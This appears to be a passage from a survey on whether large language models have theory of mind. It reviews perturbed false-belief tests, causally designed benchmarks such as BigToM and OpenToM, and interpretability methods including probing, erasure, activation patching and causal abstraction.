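| The cat is in a glass chest at first, then in a transparent box | Box | Chest | 94% |
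| The cat is on the containers, not in them | Box | Basket | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat | Box | Basket | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Box | Basket | 99% |

Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a high average. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody would credit it with over 99% mastery of multiplication. More likely, it memorised the small ones.

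### What a failure after an edit shows

Seven of Ullman's changes alter what a character could know, and the eighth asks about a different character. Each changes a cause of the correct answer, so a model that still gives the old answer is not using the changed fact properly. The result doesn't identify what the model uses instead, which might be the label or the familiar plot in which a character looks in the wrong place.

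An accidental extra space in a prompt comes closer to identifying a spurious cue. With the transparent bag, the model correctly favored "popcorn" over "chocolate", by 58% to 36%, when completing a second prompt, "She loves eating". An earlier draft of Ullman's paper had reported the opposite, apparently because of an extra space before one sentence. With that space, "chocolate" led by 53% to 39%. The space has no bearing on what Sam believes, so this is clear evidence that the model relied on something irrelevant, though on a question where it was nearly undecided.

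The main objection is that an edit can make a story harder or less clear, besides changing its answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, a revised version of the original study, Kosinski (2023) compares these failures to poor children missing an intelligence-test question because they didn't know what a regatta was. A model may fail the transparent-bag story because it doesn't understand transparency. Ullman had already conceded that some changes add complexity, and that failing when a story says "on" instead of "in" might reflect poor spatial reasoning.

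The objection fits some of the eight changes better than others. Ullman tells the model that the bag is transparent "so you can see what is inside", which leaves less for the model to work out. The question about Mark, who moved the cat, requires no new physical knowledge, and it is hard to see why his belief should be more difficult to infer than John's. The wording of the prompt mattered here too. The model assigned a 99% probability to Mark *thinking* the cat is in the basket, but only 54% to him *looking* there.

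Ambiguity is a more serious problem. If Sam can neither read the label nor see into the bag, she has no reason to believe it holds popcorn or chocolate, yet the prompt requires her to have a belief about what is inside. All four cat stories also keep a sentence from the original saying that the character doesn't know what happened while he was away. That seems to conflict with a phone call in which Mark has just told John about the move, and a reader might take it to mean that John hasn't noticed the cat in the transparent box. Asking people the same questions would show how much of the failure comes from the stories. Asking the model whether Sam can see the popcorn would show whether it fails to understand transparency or fails to connect seeing with believing.

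Kosinski also objects that eight examples built on two of the 40 tasks cannot show how often a model fails. The objection is fair, but Ullman's argument was not about failure rates. A few clear failures are enough to refute a claim that the model applies a general rule, though they provide little evidence of how far its ability extends.

### Six tasks and fifteen models

In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) tested 15 language models on six tasks, and the results varied widely. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its owner's unintended hints. Flan-T5-XXL scored 96% on questions about the behaviour of moving shapes. GPT-4 scored 79% on questions about everyday social situations but only 27% on faux pas, where a character says something tactless without realising it. Always giving the most common answer would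 have scored higher than 27%. GPT-3.5 scored 70% on ToMi overall and 46% on its false-belief questions.

They also applied Ullman's changes across Kosinski's original tasks. One researcher wrote each altered story and another checked it. For the stories in which an object moves, they report these accuracies, in percent, for an older GPT-3 model, davinci-002, and for GPT-4.

| Type of story | davinci-002 | GPT-4 |
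|---|---|---|
| Original false belief | Not stated | 97.5 |
| Someone tells the character about the move | Not stated | 83.3 |
| Question about the person who moved the object | 93.8 | 68.8 |
| Object on the containers instead of in them | 71.4 | 0 |
| Transparent containers | 66.7 | 0 |

The older model could have scored better on the altered stories without understanding more. In every altered story the right answer is the object's present location, so a model that always named that location would get all of them right and every original story wrong. A test made only of altered stories would be as easy to pass with this kind of shortcut as a test made only of false-belief stories.

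GPT-4's scores of zero are more informative, because a model that was guessing would be right some of the time. GPT-4 consistently named the old location, so it was following some rule, and in these stories that rule did not account for what the character could see on entering the room. The sample is small, with 73 stories across the five types, and some stories may have been ambiguous in the same way as Ullman's.

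Shapira and colleagues offer several explanations besides a memorised plot. People seldom write down the obvious, so a model trained on their texts may predict a surprising ending. Training a model to be helpful may also make it treat every detail as important, including a label that the character can't read. The question format also affected the results, as GPT-4 sometimes answered a multiple-choice question with "both" or "none of the above". They nevertheless conclude that the models relied on shallow rules, and that a model which fails even one such task does not have theory of mind in general. That standard is severe, since the evidence Aru and colleagues cite suggests that a distracted adult might not meet it.

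The faux pas result shows how a low score can mislead. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024) compared models with 1,907 people and also found GPT-4 weak on faux pas. Follow-up questions showed that GPT-4 did poorly because it was extremely cautious about committing to a conclusion, not because it failed to infer what the speaker knew. LLaMA2, an open model from Meta, beat the human participants on the same test, apparently because it tended to assume that people were ignorant.

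High scores can also be misleading. Shapira and colleagues noticed that models did best on the oldest data sets, which had had the most time to enter training data. On the new questions in *ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 trailed graduate students by ten points overall but beat them on false-belief questions. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the rigid form of false-belief stories and the many published examples.

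### Kosinski's controls

The revised study addresses part of this criticism. Each of its 40 tasks has a false-belief story, three similar stories in which the character's belief is true, and reversed copies of all four with the two objects or places swapped. Every story has one question about the facts and one about the belief. A model solves a task only if it answers all 16 questions correctly, which random guessing between two words would achieve once in 65,536 attempts. In the bag of popcorn task, the controls work against simple rules as follows.

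| | Sam only reads the "chocolate" label | She looks inside first | The label says "popcorn" | Her cousin tells her that it is popcorn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Chocolate | Popcorn | Popcorn | Popcorn |
| Repeat the label | Chocolate | Chocolate | Popcorn | Chocolate |
| Assume that Sam is wrong | Chocolate | Chocolate | Chocolate | Chocolate |
| Name the real contents | Popcorn | Popcorn | Popcorn | Popcorn |

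Under these rules davinci-003 solved 20% of the tasks instead of 90%. Rewriting the stories to remove flaws lowered its score to 60%, and adding the true-belief controls lowered it to 20%. Kosinski treats this second drop as a sign that the controls catch superficial patterns. But part of the drop comes from the number of questions per task, which the controls raise from four to 16. If a model's errors were independent and equally common in all the stories, its score would fall from 60% to 0.6⁴, or about 13%, even if it used no shortcut. Accuracy for each type of story, which Shapira and colleagues report, is better evidence of shortcuts.

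GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about the level of six-year-old children. It did better with misleading labels (90%) than with moved objects (60%). These results are strong evidence against the rules in the table. They don't conflict with the zeros Shapira and colleagues found, because Kosinski's controls for moved objects include no transparent containers. In those controls, the character either watches the move, hears about it, or returns to find the object back where it was.

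A slightly longer rule, "repeat the label unless Sam opens the bag or believes what somebody tells her", would still pass all four popcorn stories. This rule already partly tracks what Sam has seen and heard, and only a new kind of story, such as one with a transparent bag, would distinguish it from full tracking. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, accept that Kosinski's controls were designed to exclude simple rules, but ask for tests of other explanations, including learned associations. They recommend building a case gradually from many different experiments, as animal researchers do.

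Kosinski argued that either the models have theory of mind or the tests do not measure it. Ullman rejects this choice because the same answer can be good evidence about a child and poor evidence about a model. Psychologists already know a lot about children, including that they have been exposed to far less language than a model has. Ullman also declined to publish a program for generating altered stories, since developers could train on its output and a model could then pass without anyone knowing what it had learned. Later models do pass the classic tasks. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) find that the models do so partly with a mechanism that also responds to out-of-date photographs, which involve no one's beliefs.

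## Theory-of-mind tests designed from causal graphs, 2023 to 2026

Kosinski wrote his true-belief controls to catch models that follow particular rules, such as repeating the label, but he left out the transparent containers on which GPT-4 scored zero. A causal graph gives a more systematic way to choose controls. The test's designer draws arrows to show what affects what in a story, changes one variable at a time and uses the arrows to work out whether the right answer should change. Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) built the BigToM test this way in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*.

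### Matched stories from one template

The causal graph behind BigToM has four variables: perception, belief, desire and action. Perception affects belief, and belief and desire together affect action. In one story, a barista named Noor wants to make a drink with oat milk and fills a pitcher with it. While she is busy, a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. In the next sentence, Noor either sees the swap or doesn't, which sets the value of the perception variable. The two versions are identical up to that sentence.

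| | Noor sees the swap | Noor does not see the swap |
|---|---|---|
| What she believes is in the pitcher | Almond milk | Oat milk |
| What she does next | Reaches into the fridge for oat milk | Makes the drink with the milk in the pitcher |

Some questions go forward along the arrows, from what Noor saw to what she believes or does. In others, the model has to work backward and infer her belief from what she does, because the story leaves out what she saw. GPT-4 wrote one sentence for each variable in 200 such stories, and Gandhi and colleagues combined each story's sentences in 25 ways to get 5,000 questions.

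In paired theory-of-mind tests, a model passes a false-belief question only if it also answers the true-belief twin correctly. A model that always names the original contents gets every false-belief question right but scores zero because it gets every twin wrong. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes a subtler shortcut that the pairing also defeats. Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen, Sally moves it to the bedroom, and a model says that Anne will look in the kitchen merely because forks are usually in kitchens. That guess is wrong in a twin story where Anne watches the move.

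GPT-4 did much better than the other models, which included GPT-3.5, Claude and LLaMA-65B. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in percent when the prompt contained no worked examples. Random guessing would pass both versions 25% of the time.

| Question | Initial belief | True belief | False belief | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From perception to belief | Not stated | 99 | 98 | 97 |
| From perception to belief | Stated | 91 | 99 | 90 |
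| From perception to action | Not stated | 98 | 81 | 79 |
| From perception to action | Stated | 98 | 92 | 90 |
| From action to belief | Not stated | 86 | 53 | 40 |
| From action to belief | Stated | 62 | 77 | 40 |

"Stated" means that the story says, before the swap, that Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk. A reader already knows this because Noor has just filled the pitcher, so adding the sentence is a cue edit that doesn't change any correct answer. On the backward questions, it lowered GPT-4's true-belief accuracy by 24 points and raised its false-belief accuracy by 24. GPT-4's answers depended on the stated belief, but the combined score doesn't show this because it is 40% in both rows.

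People also found the backward questions hard, answering 82% correctly for true beliefs and 72% for false ones. Gandhi and colleagues attribute this difficulty to uncertainty about whether the character had noticed the change. Adding one worked example to the prompt raised GPT-4's combined score from 40% to 53% when the story did not state the initial belief.

GPT-4 wrote the stories and also scored highest on them, so the test may have favored it. To check this, Gandhi and colleagues had Claude 2 write a second set. GPT-4 scored about as well on that set as on the first, and higher than Claude 2 did.

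A more interesting limit is that the stories specify whether the character saw the event. A model can therefore answer every forward belief question with the rule "if she does not see it, keep her old belief." That rule follows the genuine cause, but the model does not have to work out who can see what. Gandhi and colleagues omitted this step deliberately. They regard the failures with transparent containers as errors about perception, not belief, and they report that GPT-4 made fewer of them when the story added that the character could see through the object. This finding supports Kosinski's reading of those failures. However, ordinary stories seldom mention that glass is transparent, so a model that needs this detail may still misunderstand them.

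### A mover, an observer and a rubber duck

Questions about Noor's story can be answered without considering anyone's feelings. *OpenToM* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) added questions about how one character would feel about another's action. Each of its 696 stories, 100 of which are extra long, has a mover and an observer. Language models drafted the stories from plots, and people revised them, partly to remove words such as "gratitude" and "upset" that would give the answer away.

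In the main example, Amy moves a rubber duck that Sam loves. The model has to say whether Sam's attitude to this would be positive, neutral or negative, assuming that he saw it. The graph runs as follows:

trait → intention → action → attitude ← observer's preference.

Amy is considerate, inconsiderate or "negativistic", which here means that she acts to make Sam uncomfortable. Her trait, her own taste and sometimes what she takes Sam's taste to be shape her intention, which leads to the action. Sam sees only the action, and he knows what he likes. The right answer is therefore the attitude with the highest value of

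P(attitude | do(action), observer's preference),

where do(action) treats the action as if someone had set it from outside, so that it carries no information about Amy's reasons. In this graph the do-operator makes no numerical difference. Sam's preference is the only variable that affects both the action and his attitude, and the formula already holds it fixed. The notation is still useful as a statement of what the model should ignore.

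Xu and colleagues give some movers a false belief about the observer's preference, which breaks the link between the mover's trait and the observer's reaction. If movers always understood observers, considerate ones would mostly please them, and a model could answer from the trait without reading about the action. In one example, considerate Amy wrongly thinks that Sam hates the duck, so she puts it in her backpack so he won't have to see it, but Sam only sees her taking his duck. The next table follows the plot templates and adds the attitude one would expect in each case.

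| Sam's view of the duck | Amy's belief about it | If Amy is considerate | If Amy is negativistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes it | He likes it | Makes it easier to reach: positive | Gets rid of it: negative |
| Likes it | He hates it | Puts it out of reach: negative | Shows it off: positive |
| Hates it | He hates it | Puts it out of reach: positive | Shows it off: negative |
| Hates it | He likes it | Makes it easier to reach: negative | Gets rid of it: positive |

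If Amy is wrong about Sam's taste half the time, both traits lead to positive and negative attitudes equally often. Such mistakes don't change what inconsiderate movers do, though, because these movers act only on their own taste. Measuring how far the link between trait and attitude disappeared from the finished stories would require a count of attitudes by trait, which Xu and colleagues don't publish.

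The score for answers is macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each of the three attitudes equal weight, however rare it is. GPT-4-Turbo scored 0.544, the highest of the untrained models, compared with 0.328 for random guessing. The human figure is 0.862, but it measures how well three annotators agreed with one another on a sample of 100 stories.

Training on the stories raised a Llama 2 model's score from 0.391 to 0.978 on whether a character thinks the object is still in its first place, but only from 0.375 to 0.547 on attitudes. If the trait had still predicted the attitude well, the trained model could have learned to use it, so the low attitude score is indirect evidence that the device worked.

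### The trait as a cause that the action screens off

Amy's trait is a cause of Sam's attitude, two steps upstream of the action that Sam reacts to, although Xu and colleagues call the link between trait and attitude spurious. If Amy had been inconsiderate, she might have done something else, and Sam might have felt differently. Unlike the trait, the word "secretly" in the thousand stories did not affect anything in them.

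What makes the trait spurious is that the action screens it off. Once the action and Sam's preference are known, the trait adds no information:

P(attitude | action, preference, trait) = P(attitude | action, preference).

Changing Amy's trait while keeping her action fixed does not change the correct answer, so the trait is spurious in the sense used so far. But someone who knew her trait and had not heard what she did would be right to use it. Relying on the trait here is therefore a more reasonable mistake than relying on an adverb, because the model either uses real evidence that the action has made redundant or fails to account for Sam's not having that evidence.

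Even that holds only if Sam doesn't know what Amy is like. People often judge an action by what they know of the person, and some of the stories suggest that the observer would know. One mover is "often noted for his considerate nature". Another "loved to flaunt her possessions, especially in front of Hazel", who is the observer. In such stories there is a good case for drawing an arrow directly from trait to attitude, so a model that takes the trait into account isn't plainly wrong.

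### How many errors would match by chance

To explain the low scores, Xu and colleagues checked whether the models' wrong answers matched the mover's trait. A wrong "positive" matches if the mover is considerate, and a wrong "negative" matches if the mover is inconsiderate or negativistic. Because two of the three traits match "negative", about 67% of wrong negative answers would match even if the trait had no effect on the model's answers, assuming the traits are equally common.

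| Right answer | GPT-4-Turbo's wrong answer | Errors that match the trait | Expected by chance, with equal traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Positive | 100% | 33% |
| Neutral | Negative | 79.6% | 67% |
| Positive | Negative | 100% | 67% |

The 79.6% is much less impressive when compared with its base rate. GPT-4-Turbo also had a strong general tendency to answer "negative", recognising 95% of the negative attitudes but only 26% of the positive ones and 19% of the neutral ones. This tendency produces many matches even when the trait has no influence.

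The two figures of 100% are harder to explain by chance. If ten wrong negative answers had nothing to do with the trait, all ten would match only about 2% of the time. The chance column is approximate, because the proper comparison is with stories that have the same right answer, and the traits may not be equally common in those stories.

The trait probably contributes to the errors, but the stories usually also state the mover's intention, which follows from the trait. A model that wrongly assumed Sam could read Amy's mind would make the same errors. Changing the sentence about Amy's character but not her intention or action would distinguish the two explanations.

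### Changing a cause and adding a distraction

Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, made similar edits to classic false-belief tasks. They wrote seven basic scenarios and up to ten altered versions of each, five of them based on Ullman's changes. They tested six open models from 2023 and 2024: Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B, Vicuna 33B, Yi 34B, Mixtral 8x7B and DBRX. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the alterations. "With steps" means the model first wrote down the character's belief after each sentence.

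| Version of the story | Six models, direct answer | Six models, with steps | Llama 3, direct answer | Llama 3, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.2 | 89.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Irrelevant details added | 66.7 | 78.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Question about another character | 71.5 | 77.1 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| Transparent container | 38.9 | 43.5 | 42.9 | 57.1 |
| "On" instead of "in" | 32.9 | 24.2 | 20.0 | 40.0 |
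| Known trickster gives information | 36.1 | 61.1 | 66.7 | 75.0 |
| Belief inferred from someone's tastes | 37.6 | 25.5 | 50.0 | 57.1 |

Direct answers were about as accurate with irrelevant details as without them, but accuracy fell when the edit changed what the character could see or had reason to believe. A model that follows the familiar plot would produce this pattern, since it passes cue edits and fails cause edits. The exception is the question about another character, which davinci-003 had failed in Ullman's test and these models mostly answered correctly.

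Nickel and colleagues report a steep drop for every model, which is true only for answers with steps. Accuracy on those was 28 to 51 points lower over the whole set than on the original stories. With direct answers, two models that scored below 50% on the original stories did better over the whole set. Yi rose from 42.9% to 46.5%, and Vicuna from 27.3% to 42.7%. The individual figures are also unreliable, because each seems to be based on 14 questions or fewer.

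Some of the new stories are harder. In one, Esther shakes a gift box and hears small pieces that could be chocolate truffles or liquorice. The card says that her parents are sure she will like the present, and she once told them that truffles are the only sweets she enjoys. She should therefore expect truffles, though the box contains liquorice. Reaching that answer takes several inferences besides the one about her belief, and nobody has measured how people do on these versions. Hu and colleagues point out that people also did worse when researchers altered classic stories in an earlier experiment, though not nearly as badly as the models.

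Nickel and colleagues used the written steps to look for the source of the errors. Correct steps correlated with correct answers, at 0.31 to 0.58, and they conclude that the models mostly acted on their stated reasoning. But story difficulty could be a confounder that produces the same correlation, since a difficult story is likely to cause errors in both the steps and the answer. Replacing a correct step with a wrong one and seeing whether the answer changes would be a better test.

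### The word "thinks"

The last experiment in this group found a cue in the question instead of the story. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) gave 192 short stories, 12 scenarios in 16 versions each, to 17 open-weight models from six families, including versions of Llama 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. The main character either watches the object move or is away when it moves. The model then completes a final sentence about what the character thinks ("John thinks the wine is in the...") or does ("John goes to get the wine from the..."). The versions also vary which place the story mentions first and which it mentions last, so that rules based on order score 50%.

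Changing the verb to "thinks" doesn't affect where John believes the wine to be, but across the models it raised accuracy when the belief was false and lowered it when the belief was true. Kouwenhoven and colleagues trace this to ordinary usage. A speaker who knows that Bo went to the store will usually say that Alex *knows* it, so "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" suggests that Bo may not have gone. In ordinary text, "thinks" is therefore a fairly reliable sign that a belief is false, and a model can learn this association without tracking who saw what.

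The results for OLMo 2, whose training data are public and do not contain the test stories, show how strong this tendency is. The table gives the share of stories in which the model named the old place, calculated from the published accuracies. That answer is right when the character was away and wrong when the character was watching. The last two columns measure the model's reliance on each feature as an average difference in percentage points.

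| Model size (parameters) | Away, "thinks" | Away, "goes" | Watching, "thinks" | Watching, "goes" | Effect of being away | Effect of "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 29% | 25% | 25% | 23% | 3 | 3 |
| 7 billion | 56% | 4% | 31% | 0% | 15 | 42 |
| 13 billion | 94% | 54% | 81% | 10% | 28 | 55 |
| 32 billion | 98% | 83% | 65% | 25% | 46 | 27 |

When the question uses the word "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model answers 94% of false-belief questions correctly, but it also gives the same answer in 81% of the stories where the character saw everything that happened. A test made only of false-belief questions with "thinks" would not have revealed this.

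Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that increasing model size improves performance on false beliefs but worsens it on true ones. The same results look more encouraging when measured as reliance, because the effect of the genuine cause grows with each increase in size, while the effect of the verb peaks at 13 billion parameters and then halves. But four models from one family are too few to establish a trend, and these are base models not yet trained to follow instructions. In the wider sample, instruction training weakened the interaction between verb and belief, while further training for reasoning strengthened it.

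They also intervened inside the 7-billion-parameter instruction-trained model. They took the average difference between its activations for "thinks" and "goes" questions, then added or subtracted it while the model answered questions about other stories. Subtracting it made true-belief answers more accurate, and adding it to "goes" questions made false-belief answers more accurate. This is good evidence that the contrast between the two wordings drives the answers, but the experiment used only two verbs, so it doesn't show whether "believes" or "assumes" would have the same effect.

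This cue also affects people, though much less than it affects models. Earlier work that Kouwenhoven and colleagues cite found that such verbs shift human answers in the same direction, and adults also find these true-belief stories slightly harder than the false-belief ones.

### Two worlds with the same structure

Each of these tests compares a model's answers with an answer key. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, instead test whether the answers are consistent with one another, as they would be if they came from a single causal model of how minds produce behaviour. They tested only the May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

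In the first setting, a character stands beside a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. The character has beliefs about the contents and may dislike one of the fruits. GPT-4o predicts which container the character will open. The second setting is a film festival, where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each is an action film, a romance or both. Every situation in one setting has an exact counterpart in the other, with waiting time in place of distance.

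The rational choice is the nearer option, the box, unless the character believes that the box holds only the disliked fruit and that the basket across the room holds something better. This exception covers 4 of the 27 combinations of belief and desire, so the rule "always choose the box" is right 85% of the time. In both worlds, GPT-4o's answers matched the full set of rational rules better than they matched this shortcut, although agreement with the rational rules was lower at the festival.

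If a single model of minds lay behind the answers, those for one world should predict those for the other almost perfectly.

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two worlds |
|---|---|
| The action, from beliefs and desires | 0.48 |
| Beliefs, from the action and desires | 0.78 |
| Desires, from the action and beliefs | 0.18 |
| Beliefs and desires together, from the action | 0.39 |

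The figure for desires is very low. The 0.48 for actions is less serious than it looks, because the correlation depends heavily on the few cases in which the farther option is right. Two sets of yes-or-no answers would have the same correlation if each chose the farther option 15% of the time and they agreed in 87% of cases. They would agree in 75% of cases by chance.

Muchovej and colleagues then checked whether GPT-4o's inferences matched its own predictions. By Bayes' rule, with everything else held fixed,

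P(mental state | action) ∝ P(action | mental state) × P(mental state).

Suppose a model predicts that someone who dislikes action films will skip one and wait for the romance. If told that a person skipped the action film and waited, the model should consider a dislike of action films more likely. GPT-4o did not meet this standard, or a looser one that requires only that the model predict the observed action when given the mental state it inferred.

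Muchovej and colleagues found imperfect agreement between the predictions and inferences, which is weaker than their conclusion that the two are unrelated. They used rational rules as the standard instead of having people answer both sets of questions, so nobody knows how close to perfect a person would come. People scored 82% and 72% on BigToM's backward questions, which suggests they would fall somewhat short.

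### Matching people's answers or their computations

One objection to this last study is that a learned model might have theory of mind without any such causal model. Hu and colleagues show that the answer depends on what "theory of mind" means. It can mean that people attribute mental states to others, in which case a learned model has theory of mind if its attributions match theirs. It can also mean how people make these attributions, in which case the learned model must use the same computation. A third, stricter reading also requires the computation to be theory-like, which means it must use a model of how minds cause actions to infer mental states from actions.

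Muchovej and colleagues adopt something close to the strict reading but allow the theory to be unlike a human one. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because psychologists disagree about whether people use a theory at all. Some think we imagine ourselves in the other person's place, and others think we judge mental states fairly directly from visible features. If either group is right, a definition that requires a theory could exclude humans.

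Yet matching answers is too weak a standard on its own. Hu and colleagues compare it to using a lookup table that gives the right product for every listed pair without multiplying. Developers can also extend the table by training a model on each test it fails, a risk Ullman had pointed out. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend using open models that nobody updates between tests, as the studies of perturbed tasks and of "thinks" both did. They favour testing computations, and name BigToM as an example of how to start.

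BigToM, however, records only answers. It adds control over the causes of the right answer, which can expose many shortcuts without settling how people read minds. A model that answered correctly under every change to what characters see, want and already believe would be relying on the genuine causes, whether it did so by theory, by simulation or by some method no human uses. The objection is therefore a serious one against inferring "no theory of mind" from "no single causal model", but it does not weaken the OLMo 2 results, because a character who watched the wine move knows where it is, whichever verb the question contains.

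## Interventions inside the model, 2020 to 2026

BigToM and similar tests change a story and record the model's answer. If a model's weights are public, researchers can also change the numbers it computes between reading the story and answering. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Dozens of layers update the activations in turn, partly through attention, which copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. The final token's activation in the last layer determines the next word.

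The code specifies the causal graph of this computation, so researchers don't have to infer it. There are no hidden confounders, and a researcher can set any activation to any value and rerun the rest. But the activations have no labels, so it isn't obvious which of the thousands, if any, represent what Sally saw.

### What a successful probe shows

Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier, on a model's activations to try to find out what information they contain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) dates the peak of this research to 2016–2019. In 2024, Zhu, Zhang and Wang used simple probes to read the beliefs of different characters from a language model's activations.

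Suppose that for 95% of the thousand false-belief stories, a probe correctly predicts whether the character was away. The model may be using the character's absence to choose its answer, or it may represent the absence but base its answer on the word "secretly". Or it may not represent absence at all. The probe is itself a trained model, so it could have learned to detect only that word, which would also make it right 95% of the time.

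*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) cites two earlier warnings about probing. Hewitt and Liang (2019) showed that probes can beat chance even when the labels are noise. Ravichander and colleagues (2020) found that models encode linguistic properties that their task does not require.

### Erasing a property

Elazar and colleagues therefore removed the property and measured what happened to the model's output. They trained a linear probe, whose weights pick out one or more directions in the space of activations. For a single direction w of length 1, they replaced each activation h with

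h′ = h − (w · h)w,

which deletes the part of h that lies along w and leaves the rest. A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so they repeated the procedure until a probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label.

Deleting directions could harm a model regardless of what they represent, so the researchers also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. They tested how well BERT predicted words that were visible in its input. Its accuracy was 94% before any deletion.

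| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word prediction after erasing the property | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
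| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, yet erasing this information did not lower the model's performance. Erasing the broad part of speech lowered performance by 32 points, while erasing random directions lowered it by about four. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much performance fell when the property was erased.

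Elazar and colleagues also conclude that grammatical relations are important for predicting words, but their evidence is weak. Their test removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and almost any model would fail after losing that many. Deleting random dimensions did nearly as much damage.

The null result for phrases also has limits. The researchers erased information about phrase boundaries just before the output, and they suggest that BERT may use it in earlier layers. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, erasing this information lowered its accuracy by about one point.

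Erasure can also remove too much. In the thousand stories, a probe trained to detect absence would partly learn to detect "secretly", so erasing what it learned would remove some of both. If the model's answers then changed, the loss of "secretly" could be the cause. Elazar and colleagues check for such side effects by giving the model the correct labels for the erased property and retraining the output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for four of the six properties and almost fully, to 93%, for the detailed part of speech, but only to 74% for grammatical relations.

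### Copying activations between stories

Activation patching replaces an activation instead of deleting part of it. The researcher runs the model on two stories, saves an activation from one run and inserts it at the same place in the other.

In an invented example, Sally is out of the room in the original story and watching in the second story, and the stories are otherwise the same. The model gives "basket" a probability of 0.90 in the original and 0.10 in the second. The researcher reruns the original but replaces the activation M, at the end of the sentence about Sally's whereabouts in layer 15, with its value from the second story. The probability of "basket" falls to 0.26. The indirect effect through M is

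P(basket | original, do(M = M₂)) − P(basket | original) = 0.26 − 0.90 = −0.64,

where M₂ is the value from the second story. Changing the whole story has an effect of 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80, so this one activation transmits 80% of it. Measuring how much of an effect passes through a chosen component is called causal mediation analysis.

Unlike a probe, this test shows that the model's output depends on the activation, though what the activation represents is less certain. If the second story had also left out "secretly", the patch would have carried that difference too. As with edited stories, the remedy is to use one pair that differs only in what Sally saw and another that differs only in whether "secretly" appears.

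According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), patching allows researchers "to make definitive causal claims". *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) is more cautious. It cites work by Zhang, Heimersheim and Nanda, and says that patching results can vary substantially with the choice of measure and method. It adds that these results show that a component contributes in a particular set-up, but don't explain the model's whole algorithm.

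### Testing a proposed algorithm

Causal abstraction tests an explanation of the whole computation. Researchers write down an algorithm that might describe what the model does and match each of its variables to a set of activations. They then make the same replacement in both. If the explanation is right, then for any original story and second story,

model's output with do(activation = its value in the second story) = algorithm's output with do(variable = its value in the second story).

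The share of story pairs for which this holds is called interchange intervention accuracy.

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) applied this to theory of mind. They wrote a new set of stories, CausalToM, because changing one detail of an existing story often made the rest incoherent. In a typical story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to answer what one of them believes a container holds. The prompt includes the rules that characters form beliefs only from what they do or observe, and that the model should answer "unknown" if a character has no belief.

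In the algorithm that Prakash and colleagues propose, the model labels each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. It stores the labels of Bob and the bottle alongside the label of the beer. When a question mentions Bob and the bottle, the model finds where it stored their labels and retrieves the label "first drink". It uses that label to find the word "beer". The researchers call each of these retrievals a lookback. The table shows where they found each step in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers.

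| Step | Token | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Label characters and containers as first or second | The characters and containers | 20–34 |
| Store those labels with the drink's label | The drinks | 33–38 |
| Hold the label of the drink that answers the question | The last token before the answer | 34–52 |
| Use the label to fetch the drink's name | The last token before the answer | 52–56 |

In the Sally-Anne example, the order in which a story mentions two containers was a spurious cue. Here the model uses order to label the items in each sentence. If the writer puts Carla's sentence first, all its labels change together, and the model can still find her drink when asked about it.

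### An answer that neither story supports

The most convincing experiment concerns the last two steps. In the original story, the question is about Carla's cup, and the right answer is coffee, the second drink. In the second story, Carla comes first and the drinks are different, so the right answer is tea, the first drink. Prakash and colleagues copied the last token's activation from the second story into the original.

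| Layer of the copied activation | What the algorithm says it contains | Predicted answer in the original story |
|---|---|---|
| 34–52 | The label "first drink" | Beer |
| After 56 | The word "tea" | Tea |

Both predictions were correct. After layer 56, the answer changed to the second story's drink in all 80 pairs tested. In layers 34 to 52, it consistently changed to beer, which is not the right answer to either question. An activation that only stored the word "tea" could not produce this result.

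The algorithm also correctly predicts when an intervention will have no effect. The researchers swapped the labels of the characters and containers while holding the drinks' activations fixed, and the model answered with the other drink. When they let the drinks' activations update too, the answer mostly stayed the same, because the stored labels and the labels in the question changed together and still matched.

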